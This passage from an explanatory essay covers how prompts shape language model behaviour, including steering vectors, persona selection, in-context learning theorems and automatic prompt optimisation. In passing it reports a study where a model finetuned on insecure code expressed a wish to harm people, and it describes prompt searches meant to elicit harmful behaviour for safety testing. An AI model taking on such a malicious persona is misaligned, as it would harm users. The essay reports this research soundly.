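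Davidson and colleagues adapted this to written instructions by replacing them with uninformative text in step 2. They then gave models a question with no instruction or demonstration, and added the instruction vector to the activations about a third of the way through the layers. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. A single vector that makes a model carry out a task is very close to what Chollet meant by a program key.

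The 20 heads that mattered most for demonstrations were largely different from the 20 that mattered most for instructions, even when the task was the same. The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. This fits poorly with the comparison to a database, which should have one entry for each task. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their activations for the two kinds of prompt were also more alike. Perhaps instructions and demonstrations start a task by separate routes that partly converge, which would explain why using both in one prompt often helps.

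### Adding evidence and shifting the prior

Adding a function vector is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a single Bayesian account of steering and prompting. In this account, demonstrations add evidence for a task. Steering acts like a change in the prior, because it pushes towards the task by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

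The account is simplest in log-odds. If a task has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, so the two influences should simply add up:

log-odds of the task = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

N is the number of demonstrations and m is the strength of steering. The constant b is the log-odds without demonstrations or steering, a is the weight on steering, and γ is the weight on demonstrations. The exponent makes each new demonstration have less effect than the last, as earlier studies had found.

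In one of their tests, a model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers had switched the labels, so that good news might get the label "Negative", and the model had to pick up the new scheme from the demonstrations. They built a steering vector that pointed from the ordinary labels to the switched ones, roughly by subtracting the average activations for the first from those for the second. Then they varied the number of demonstrations and the strength of steering, and measured the probability of the switched label.

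The equation predicts an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. The first demonstrations have little visible effect, then the probability rises steeply and levels off. Steering towards the new labels should move the curve to the left, so that fewer demonstrations are needed, and steering away from them should move it to the right. The models' behaviour followed this pattern. To test the equation on results it had not been fitted to, the researchers left out some steering strengths when fitting it, then predicted the results for those strengths. In the relabelling task, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.96. In the main experiments, which used five sets of yes-or-no questions asking whether the model agreed with a statement, the average correlation was 0.98. The equation also predicted how many demonstrations it would take for the new behaviour to become more likely than the old one.

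The same arithmetic extends the translation example. The prior odds of translation are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and each demonstration multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.01, or 50. Suppose that steering multiplies the prior odds by four, which makes them even:

| Demonstrations | Probability of translation | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.926 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.9996 |

Steering adds 1.39 to the log-odds in every row, about a third of the 3.91 that a demonstration adds. This raises the probability by 30 percentage points when there are no demonstrations and by almost nothing when there are two.

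A theoretical paper, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), reaches a similar result without assuming Bayesian inference. In its simplified model of a network, steering multiplies the probability of each next token by an exponential factor, which is again equivalent to adding in log-odds.

The equation has four adjustable constants and describes averages over many prompts, so a good fit does not show that a model performs Bayesian inference internally. The equation fails under strong steering, when the model's answers drift towards chance. In at least one model, Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The derivation assumes that steering towards one concept does not affect the others, but *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering towards sadness also affected a model's belief in anger.

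The fit also doesn't establish that the model had learned the switched labels in training. The constant b is fitted to the data, and a very low b gives the same curve whether the scheme was a rare but familiar task or one the model had to construct from the demonstrations.

### Selecting a speaker

The hidden property in the sum over tasks could be the person who is supposed to be writing rather than a task. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a pretrained model as a mixture of personas. On this view, continuing a conversation amounts to choosing a speaker who fits what has come before, then choosing that speaker's next line. A short prompt fits many speakers, so repeated runs can sound like different people, but a long life story in the prompt narrows the choice to something like one person.

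Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, applied this idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that posttraining then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. In 2021, researchers could get a rough assistant from a model that had only been pretrained by starting the prompt with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. Posttraining makes such a prompt unnecessary, so part of the selection happens before the user types anything.

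The proposal makes predictions about training, because it treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. A model whose training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code did not do this. Bayes' rule can explain the difference. A malicious programmer is more likely than a careful one to write security holes that nobody requested, so unrequested holes are evidence of malice. If the user asked for them, both programmers would write them, so the code is only weak evidence about who wrote it.

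If posttraining selects from what a model learned in pretraining, many of the mechanisms the posttrained model uses should already exist in the pretrained one. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested this for emotion and found that simple classifiers could detect it as accurately in the activations of pretrained models as in those of their posttrained versions. But "selection" may be too simple a description, since *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which posttraining assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than from a single one.

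Some behaviour doesn't look like any character's. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failing, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if every strange answer counts as a poor portrayal, none can be evidence against their theory. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it, but it isn't clear how anyone would recognise such text.

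The paper leaves open how complete its account is. The model may be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, or it may have alien aims and only play the part of the Assistant. Between these extremes, posttraining may add a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which could serve a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged.

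Marks and colleagues wrote a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and tails meant one that it avoids. When the model continued the user's message from the words "it came up", it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two about equal probability. Posttraining had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user, which a theory about the Assistant's character does not obviously predict. Marks and colleagues do not think that observations like this one settle the matter.

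Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the work, questions whether the theory will hold for future models. Personas come from pretraining, so longer and more intensive posttraining could make models less like them. Reinforcement learning has produced expert chess and Go players from random weights, with no human games to imitate, so it can create goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a persona. Posttraining grew substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory predicted behaviour no less well that year, but they did not measure this.

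## The view that prompts change what the model computes

Supporters of this view hold that a prompt can supply part of the computation, rather than only select a task the model learned in training. They argue that reading a context has the same effect as changing the weights, that a prompt can serve as a program, and that writing intermediate text gives a model extra steps of computation. Researchers have proved theorems that support each of these claims. The disagreement is mostly about what the theorems assume and how well they apply to the models people use.

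### Context as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) studied the transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. They proved that a block that processes a question with some context gives exactly the same output as one that processes the question alone with slightly different weights.

The proof is short. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for a token of the question when there is no context, and let *d* be the change that the context makes, so that the output with the context is *a + d*. The feed-forward network first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W, which gives Wa + Wd. To get the same result from *a* alone, we need to add a matrix M to W such that Ma = Wd. Many matrices would do, and the smallest of them (measured by the sum of its squared entries) is

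M = (W d) aᵀ / |a|²

This works because aᵀa equals |a|², so multiplying M by *a* gives Wd. Everything after that first multiplication is the same in both cases, including the final output.

For example, take W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the result is W(1, 1) = (2, 1). Without it, the formula gives

M = [[0, 0], [1, 0]], so W + M = [[2, 0], [1, 1]]

and multiplying this by (1, 0) again gives (2, 1). The update has rank 1, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is also very targeted, because it makes no difference to vectors at right angles to *a*. Both W and W + M turn (0, 1) into (0, 1).

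Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, which requires a second correction, a vector added near the end of the block. Dherin and colleagues note that the matrix resembles the weight edits some researchers use to change a single fact in a model, and that the vector resembles those used in activation steering. They checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer, where the outputs of the two computations differed by about a millionth. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), Innocenti and Achour extended the proof to every token position and block, and to the rescaling steps in standard transformers. They tested it only for generating a single token.

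This does not mean that a prompt retrains the model. The hardware never computes M, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit. M also differs for each token the block processes, so no single set of new weights reproduces the context's effect exactly. As an approximate substitute, the researchers fitted one fixed matrix to the updates for up to 100 sample questions in a one-layer transformer. The more questions they used, the better the matrix worked on new ones.

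A more serious limit, which Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. Ordinary multiplication shows why. In 3 × 5, changing the 5 to 6 has the same effect as changing the 3 to 3.6, because both give 18. The formula gives the same update, (3 × 1) × 5 / 25 = 0.6. So the existence of an equivalent weight change doesn't show that anything was learned. The equivalence also holds for recurrent networks, an older design that is worse at in-context learning, so it cannot explain why transformers are good at it.

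It does, however, refute the argument people sometimes make that a model cannot learn from a prompt because its weights are fixed. For each token, some weight change would have had the same effect as the prompt. Whether the model has learned depends on whether that change is the kind that learning would produce.

### A step of gradient descent

Developers train models by gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. If reading demonstrations had the same effect as a gradient descent step on them, it would be fair to call it learning. Dherin and colleagues show that the two effects are exactly the same in a simplified case that uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies vectors by the raw scores.

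Suppose that the prompt gives the demonstrations x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and then asks for y when x = 3. A learner that assumes y = ωx and starts with ω = 0 would measure its error as

L(ω) = ½ [(ω × 1 − 2)² + (ω × 2 − 4)²]

The slope of this function at ω = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent moves ω to 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

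A linear attention layer with suitable weights reaches 6 without computing ω. It scores each demonstration by multiplying −0.2, the demonstration's x and the new x, which gives −0.6 and −1.2. It then multiplies each y by its score and adds the results, which gives −0.6 × 2 − 1.2 × 4 = −6. The next layer reverses the sign. The arithmetic matches one gradient step for any demonstrations and any starting value of ω. A single step doesn't always give the right answer, and with a step size of 0.1, both methods would have predicted 3.

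Dherin and colleagues trace this idea to a group of papers from 2022 and 2023. Garg and colleagues trained standard transformers to predict a function's values from examples in the prompt, and the models did about as well as least squares, the usual statistical method. Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers can emulate gradient descent and other learning algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear transformers trained on such tasks learn to make updates similar to those of gradient descent. Dai and colleagues concluded from experiments on large GPT models that in-context learning works as implicit finetuning, but their mathematical analysis also assumed linear attention.

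Dherin and colleagues chose the weights by hand in the exact result above, so that result shows only that a transformer could work this way. They also warn that almost any sequence of changes can be rewritten to look like gradient descent, so the form of the equation is not evidence that a model is doing it. Their experiments are more informative. They took a transformer trained on linear regression (predicting y from x when y is a linear function of x) and compared its implicit updates with real finetuning on the same demonstrations. The two reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. The implicit updates also stabilized as the prompt grew longer, whereas those of a recurrent network did not.

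But this transformer was trained on linear regression throughout. Training had taught it how to find the function in each prompt, even though the function itself was new. A defender of task selection can say that the learned task is "fit a line to these examples" and that the model only infers the slope from the prompt. Researchers have to test language models to find out whether they can learn an unfamiliar kind of task from a prompt.

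### Prompts as programs

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved the stronger result that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. A function is computable if it can be computed by some Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The transformer cannot have memorised all these functions, since there are infinitely many, and the prompt cannot list the answers, because the same prompt has to work for inputs of any length.

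Qiu and colleagues proved this by building the transformer. They first designed a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, divided into cells that hold 0 or 1. Each tape has a head that points to one cell. A program is a list of instructions to move a head, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the cell under a head holds a certain value. The prompt is the program, written in a vocabulary of 23 tokens.

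In this scheme, two cells store each bit of the input: 10 stands for 0, 11 stands for 1, and 00 is blank. A program that reverses a single bit could look like this:

| Instruction in the prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AR | Move one cell right on tape A |
| A?+++@ | If this cell holds 1, jump ahead three instructions |
| A1 | Write 1 |
| # | Halt |
| A0 | Write 0 |
| # | Halt |

If the input is 1, the transformer writes AR, then =+++@ to record that it jumped, then A0 and #. The tape now holds 10, so the transformer answers 0. If the input is 0, it writes AR, then a slash to record that it did not jump, then A1 and #, and answers 1.

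In place of tapes, the transformer uses its chain of thought, which records every move and every symbol written. It uses attention to compute from this record where each head is and what the cell under it holds. It then finds the next instruction in the prompt and adds another step to the record. The input is also given as a record of steps, as if the machine had just written it on tape A. If a Turing machine needs *t* steps, the length of the chain of thought grows no faster than *t* log *t*, so the method is fairly efficient.

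This transformer's weights contain one general procedure, which is to find the next instruction and carry it out. The program for reversing a bit is in the prompt. So this is a clear case, at least in theory, of a prompt supplying something that the model needs and does not have. Similarly, we don't normally say that a computer's processor already contained all the software that anyone will ever write for it. Someone could still say that every prompt selects the same learned task, running programs, but selecting that task would achieve nothing without a program to run.

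The theorem does not show that ChatGPT works like this. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and the proof gives no reason to think that training on human text would produce them. They also assume exact arithmetic, a chain of thought of any length, and attention that uses only the best-matching tokens instead of blending all of them. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists for every computable function, but you need to know the algorithm already to write one.

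A trained model can play a similar role when connected to an external memory. Schuurmans (2023) showed this in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, using Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, without changing its weights. A short, simple program repeatedly fetches a prompt from the memory, gives it to the model, and stores the values that the model assigns in its reply. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system simulate a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which is known to be able to simulate any other Turing machine. Only a finite number of different prompts can occur, so he could check the model's reply to each one and then prove that the system works for runs of any length.

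The external memory is essential because a model that reads a limited amount of text has finitely many possible inputs. Each prompt that involves a choice begins with worked examples of statements of the form "if 1==1 then …", and the model only has to evaluate one more. Universality therefore requires very little skill from the model, and it is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, where reliability matters more. A model that carried out each step correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would finish a 1,000-step program without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

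### Written working as extra steps

Qiu and colleagues' transformer needs its chain of thought because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the calculation is. Parity is the standard example. The task is to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s (parity 1) or an even number (parity 0). For 1011, a model can write down the parity of the bits it has read so far:

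| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry depends only on the entry before it and the next bit. A string of a thousand bits takes more steps, but no step is harder. A model that has to answer immediately must instead combine all the bits within its fixed number of layers.

According to Qiu and colleagues, Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot compute parity without a chain of thought. The theorem applies to a fixed network that has to handle strings of every length, and it depends on how one idealises attention. A network could handle a four-bit string without written steps by averaging the bits and storing the fact that averages of a quarter and three quarters mean an odd number of 1s. This gets harder as the string grows. In a thousand-bit string, the averages for 500 and 501 1s differ by only a thousandth.

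Transformers that can write only a fixed number of intermediate tokens can compute far less than a Turing machine, but they can compute more as that number grows. Pérez and colleagues had proved that any computable function can be computed by some transformer with a long enough chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that the number of tokens only has to grow in proportion to the number of steps a Turing machine would take. These results allowed a different transformer for each function, whereas Qiu and colleagues needed only one.

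A prompt that asks for the running total helps with parity because it lets the model use its own output as input for the next step. The model could already combine two bits, and the prompt doesn't retrieve a stored answer. A defender of task selection can correctly reply that the prompt selects the task of writing out the working, but this doesn't by itself explain why writing out the working succeeds where answering directly can't.

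These theorems describe what suitable weights make possible, but a particular model may use its written working differently. If it used the text as the parity example does, a wrong entry would make the answer wrong. Kambhampati's laboratory found a task on which incorrect intermediate text did no harm, so the benefit there must have come from something other than carrying correct results forward. Meaningless filler tokens can also help models recall facts, even though they carry no result from one step to the next.

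### What a prefix can do to attention

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) contains the best-known argument for the limits of prompting. The paper analyses the effect of putting a prefix before a user's text. The prefix can be ordinary text, a soft prompt, or, in prefix-tuning, adjustable vectors at the start of every layer. Prefix-tuning is the most powerful of the three. Any text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix-tuning prefix, so a limit on prefix-tuning applies to all three.

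The limit follows from the softmax. Suppose that without a prefix, a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. A prefix then takes half of the attention, leaving 30% for the first word and 20% for the second. The ratio is still three to two, because it depends only on the scores of the two words, and the prefix doesn't change those. If α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, then

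output with prefix = (1 − α) × output without prefix + α × contribution of the prefix

The prefix can add something to the output and reduce the rest, but it cannot make the token attend more to the second word than to the first. Finetuning can, because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts can bring out a model's existing skills, and can sometimes combine them to solve similar new tasks, but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns. They also found that finetuning could teach such tasks, even with no more trainable parameters than the prefix had. A later version of their paper, which Genewein and colleagues quote, says only that prompts and prefixes "may not be able to" teach such tasks.

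That caution seems right, because the argument treats the vectors of the two words as fixed, which is true only in the first layer. By the second layer, the prefix has already changed the vectors that attention compares, so the ratio can change too. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefix-tuning considerably altered the attention patterns of language models, and longer prefixes altered them more. Prefix-tuning still performed badly, so its weakness probably has another cause. Some of the measured change may just be attention moving to the prefix, which the formula allows. Either way, the theorem does not show that a prompt leaves a deep model's routing of information unchanged.

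A year later, the same three researchers showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and they gave bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision. The two results are compatible, though they sound like opposites, because the earlier one is about what a prefix can do to whatever weights a model happens to have, and the later one shows that there are weights for which prefixes are extremely powerful. For functions that turn one sequence into another, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that the network's depth must also grow in proportion to the sequence's length. With less convenient weights, soft prompts can fail on very small problems. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023)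 constructs a dataset that a fixed one-layer transformer cannot learn from a soft prompt. Two of its examples share a token, and the outputs for that token are too closely linked for one prompt to get both right.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proved that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a very wide class of smooth functions given the right soft prompt. The prompt makes attention work like a standard statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values, with nearby points counting for more. Chollet thinks a language model's weights contain a database that interpolates in much the same way, but in Hsu and Lai's construction the prompt serves as the database. This is good evidence that a soft prompt can supply a computation.

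### Limits on text prompts

Ordinary text is less powerful than soft vectors because there are fewer possible prompts. Petrov and colleagues show this by counting. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and questions and answers are each one token long. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign an answer to each question, but only three one-token prompts, which can specify at most three of those assignments. A single soft vector can specify any of the 27, at least in a transformer built for the purpose. The researchers saw the same contrast in LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta. Using each of its 32,000 tokens alone as a prompt, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and their search was not exhaustive.

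Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that even a long text prompt has almost no effect on the average probability of an answer's tokens if the answer is much longer than the prompt. The prompt may strongly affect the beginning of the answer, but its influence fades as the model writes more.

If the prompt is much longer than the question and the answer, the question has little effect on the output. Suppose the most relevant token in a transformer can get at most 20 times as much attention as the least relevant. A ten-token question after a prompt of 10,000 tokens then gets at most 200 / (200 + 10,000) of the attention, or about 2%. With a prompt of a million tokens, that maximum falls to about 0.02%. Yu and colleagues proved that a long enough prompt makes a fixed transformer give nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same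 length and the same last token. The last token is an exception because its vector also passes directly from layer to layer.

Yu and colleagues conclude that no prompt of reasonable length can make a fixed transformer solve every task. This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues' result because the two proofs make different assumptions. In Qiu and colleagues' transformer, attention ignores everything except the best matches, so a long prompt doesn't dilute it. Yu and colleagues also require the answer to follow the question immediately, which leaves no room for a chain of thought unless the working counts as part of the answer.

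It isn't clear how much these limits matter in practice. People routinely put a long document before a short question and get a sensible answer, so the inputs people use must often be too short for the question to disappear. Yu and colleagues also show that some transformers avoid both problems if the prompt grows in proportion to the answer.

Even if a suitable prompt exists, it may be very hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given transformer has a prompt that reaches a given score on a task is NP-complete, even if the task consists of one question and one answer. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. But this result is about the worst case, and the prompts people need may be much easier to find.

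### Tasks with no prior probability

On the Bayesian account, a prompt cannot give any probability to a task that had none before. Genewein and colleagues' coin networks had learned only to predict coins, so no text prompt could make them do anything else. The rule restricts a model less when it has learned a wider range of tasks, and Genewein and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, Solomonoff's predictor. This idealised forecaster, which cannot be built exactly, gives some prior probability to every process a computer could simulate. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can make it approximate any such process as closely as one likes. The prompt may have to be extremely long, since it consists of longer and longer samples of the target behaviour, and nobody knows whether a short prompt would always be enough.

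Genewein and colleagues also describe a predictor that treats its prompt as a program specifying what to predict. A prompt can make this predictor predict the mixture of two coins, which no prompt could make the trained networks do. The construction is artificial, as they say, but Qiu and colleagues' transformer relies on the same idea.

The disagreement between task selection and changed computation is smaller than it looks in such cases. If a model has learned the task of carrying out whatever procedure the prompt describes, then a prompt with a new procedure both selects that task and specifies the procedure to run. How general and reliable this ability is in real models remains in dispute. GPT-4 nearly always failed at the rarer shift ciphers, even though an instruction like "go back two letters" is very short, while o1 did much better on rare tasks.

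## Is finding a good prompt a search, and over what?

Chollet describes prompt engineering as a search through the programs stored in a model, much like trying different keywords in Google to find a piece of software. Similar wordings lead to slightly different programs, and the first wording someone thinks of may not lead to the best program, so they have to try several.

He also argues from this that models do not understand requests. Changing "rewrite" to "rephrase" gives a model no new information about what the user wants. If the model understood the request, he says, either word would work and nobody would need to search.

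But people also answer differently when a question is reworded, which is why survey designers test several versions. We don't usually conclude that the respondents failed to understand. So the argument has to be about how much a model's answers change compared with people's. Chollet also counts adding "think step by step" as a change that gives no information about the task. That is true, but the phrase gets the model to write out its working, which could help even a model that understood the question perfectly, just as writing out a sum helps people who understand it.

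### How much rewording changes the answer

Rewording seems to affect individual answers much more than average scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each asked in several equivalent wordings. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the models often got a question right in one wording and wrong in another, at rates that reached more than 23%.

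The models often answered a question correctly in at least one wording, and Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had the knowledge but retrieved it inconsistently. But some of these successes could be luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guessed independently on each of five wordings would have a 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, chance of getting at least one right. The models also performed better when they paraphrased questions for themselves, which is better evidence because this method doesn't depend on knowing which wording gives the right answer.

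Paraphrasing can also lower smaller models' average accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion weights lost 6 to 10 percentage points on paraphrased school science questions. The text-retrieval view predicts this drop if the original questions were in the training data, but the paraphrases may just have been less clear.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording questions had no reliable effect on what four models chose to attend to first. One model rewrote the questions, and two others removed any rewrites that changed the meaning, leaving 262 rewrites. But the researchers compared average rates, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

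### Searching for facts

The first systematic searches for prompts were meant to measure how many facts a model had stored. Researchers tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, on LAMA, a benchmark that covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. A person had written one prompt per relation, such as "X was born in ___". With these prompts, BERT filled 31.1% of the gaps correctly.

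Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, argued that this figure was a lower bound, because BERT might have learned a fact from text worded differently from the prompt. BERT's top answer for "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but for "DirectX is created by" it was Microsoft, which is correct. To find better prompts, the researchers collected phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a known fact. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. The best single prompt for each relation raised accuracy to 34.1%, and combining the answers from several prompts raised it to 39.6%.

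A year later, *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense. The method places a few adjustable tokens after the name and improves them one at a time. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the correct answers more probable, tests the most promising ones, and keeps the best. The search used different facts from those in the test. The method reached 43.3% with a single prompt per relation.

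Many of the resulting prompts are unreadable. One prompt for finding out what position an athlete plays was the athlete's name followed by "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". The best prompt the method found for getting RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to judge a film review added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to the review. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly with this prompt and 85.2% with a hand-written one.

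Phrases from Wikipedia work as prompts, which fits the text-retrieval view. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, suggests that paraphrases may work better when they are closer to the training text. Similarity to the training text can't explain why the unreadable prompts work, since they resemble no ordinary text. But they contain words like "striker" and "defensive" that indicate a subject, so they might still select a task.

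### Prompts that carry answers

An automatic search learns from examples with answers, so the higher scores could also come from information the prompt passes on from those examples, rather than from what the model knows. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this by searching for prompts on a network with BERT's design but random weights. Such a network has stored no facts, so any correct answers must come from the search.

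Soft prompts are made of adjustable vectors instead of words. On a slightly reduced version of the test, they got 50.8% of the facts right with the trained BERT and 19.9% with the untrained one. AutoPrompt's word prompts got none right with the untrained BERT.

The prompts for the untrained network worked mainly by making it give the most common answer. In LAMA, "Antarctica" is the correct answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on. Word prompts could do something similar with the trained BERT. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning proper nouns and correct answers from their prompts, but one prompt still made BERT predict "bishop" as the position held by every person in the test. Just adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of people for whom BERT predicted "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%.

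A short prompt can carry only a limited amount of information. BERT has about 29,000 tokens to choose from, so each token carries at most 15 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and five tokens carry at most about 75. That is enough to indicate a common answer, but far too little to list the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

To see how much this mattered, Zhong and colleagues separated the facts that simple methods could predict from the search's examples alone. For instance, an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. They then scored each kind of prompt on these facts and on the rest:

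| Prompts | Predictable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Hand-written and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompts | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 percentage points over hand-written prompts on the predictable facts but only 2.4 on the others. Much of its apparent success at bringing out knowledge therefore probably came from the examples. The soft prompts gained 8.7 points on the other facts, so they probably brought out some knowledge that hand-written prompts had missed. Zhong and colleagues caution that some of those facts may also have been predictable in ways their simple methods did not detect.

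This is evidence for the changed-computation view's claim that a prompt can supply information the model lacks. But these prompts mostly supplied information about which answers were common, which is far less than a new ability.

### Searching through tasks instead of wordings

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, give a general definition of the search. Let U be a utility, meaning a score for each possible continuation. The aim is to find the prompt z that maximises

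J(z) = the average of U over the model's continuations of z

If U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, J is accuracy. Baker and colleagues are mainly interested in safety testing, where U would be high for harmful behaviour, so the search would find prompts that cause it before anyone releases the model.

Searching the prompts directly is hard because there are so many. Even if a model has only two tokens, there are 64 prompts of six tokens and about 10¹⁵ of fifty. Baker and colleagues' alternative is to search through the model's beliefs about which task it is doing. On the Bayesian account, J is a sum over tasks:

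J(z) = Σ (average utility if this is the task) × p(task | z)

In the earlier example with copying and translation, suppose that "fromage" scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Translation then has an average utility of 0.9 and copying has 0, so the best prompt is the one that makes translation most probable.

Baker and colleagues tried this on small transformers trained on sequences of 0s and 1s. If each task is a coin with a different bias, the method works as follows:

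1. Let the model write 5,000 long sequences with no prompt. The share of 1s in each sequence indicates one coin, and together they show how probable the model considers each bias.
2. Work out the average utility of each of these coins.
3. Choose a recipe for prompts, such as "each token is a 1 with a probability of 0.3", and give more weight to coins that would be likely to produce such prompts.
4. Adjust the recipe to raise the weighted average utility.
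5. Turn the recipe into an actual prompt, such as fifty tokens of which fifteen are 1s.

The search runs the model only in the first step and can reuse the same sequences for any other utility. The researchers compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard direct search that, like AutoPrompt, uses gradients to replace individual tokens.

The results were mixed. When each token's probability depended on the one before it and the goal was to imitate a given pattern, searching through tasks did much better than direct search at both prompt lengths. With ordinary coins and the same goal, both methods found the best six-token prompts, and direct search did at least as well with fifty tokens. In another test, 0 stood for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, and the model had to write a balanced string of four brackets. For the transformer whose tokens depended on the previous one,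 one version of searching through tasks found the best six-token prompt in every run. With fifty tokens, direct search found prompts that gave balanced strings 61% of the time, but no version of searching through tasks got above about 2%.

So a search through tasks is possible, at least in networks trained in a way that makes the Bayesian account nearly exact, but even there it can miss much better prompts. Baker and colleagues accept that real language models fit the account loosely at best, so this result is only weak evidence that people who try out prompts are searching through tasks. They also cite Wenliang and colleagues, who found that the intuitive prompt is often not the best one, even for coins.

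### Optimisers that write instructions

Newer optimisers look less like a search for keywords. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the optimiser runs the current prompt on a few examples and shows a language model what happened, including feedback such as compiler error messages. The language model works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same examples, the optimiser keeps it and tests it on a larger set. The optimiser chooses which prompt to revise next from those that did best on at least one example, because always revising the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck.

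Agrawal and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. They allowed reinforcement learning 24,000 attempts at each task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. These are some of the scores for Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model:

| Method | Questions that need several searches | Competition mathematics | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.3 | 27.3 | 45.2 |
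| Reinforcement learning | 43.3 | 38.0 | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 32.0 | 54.9 |

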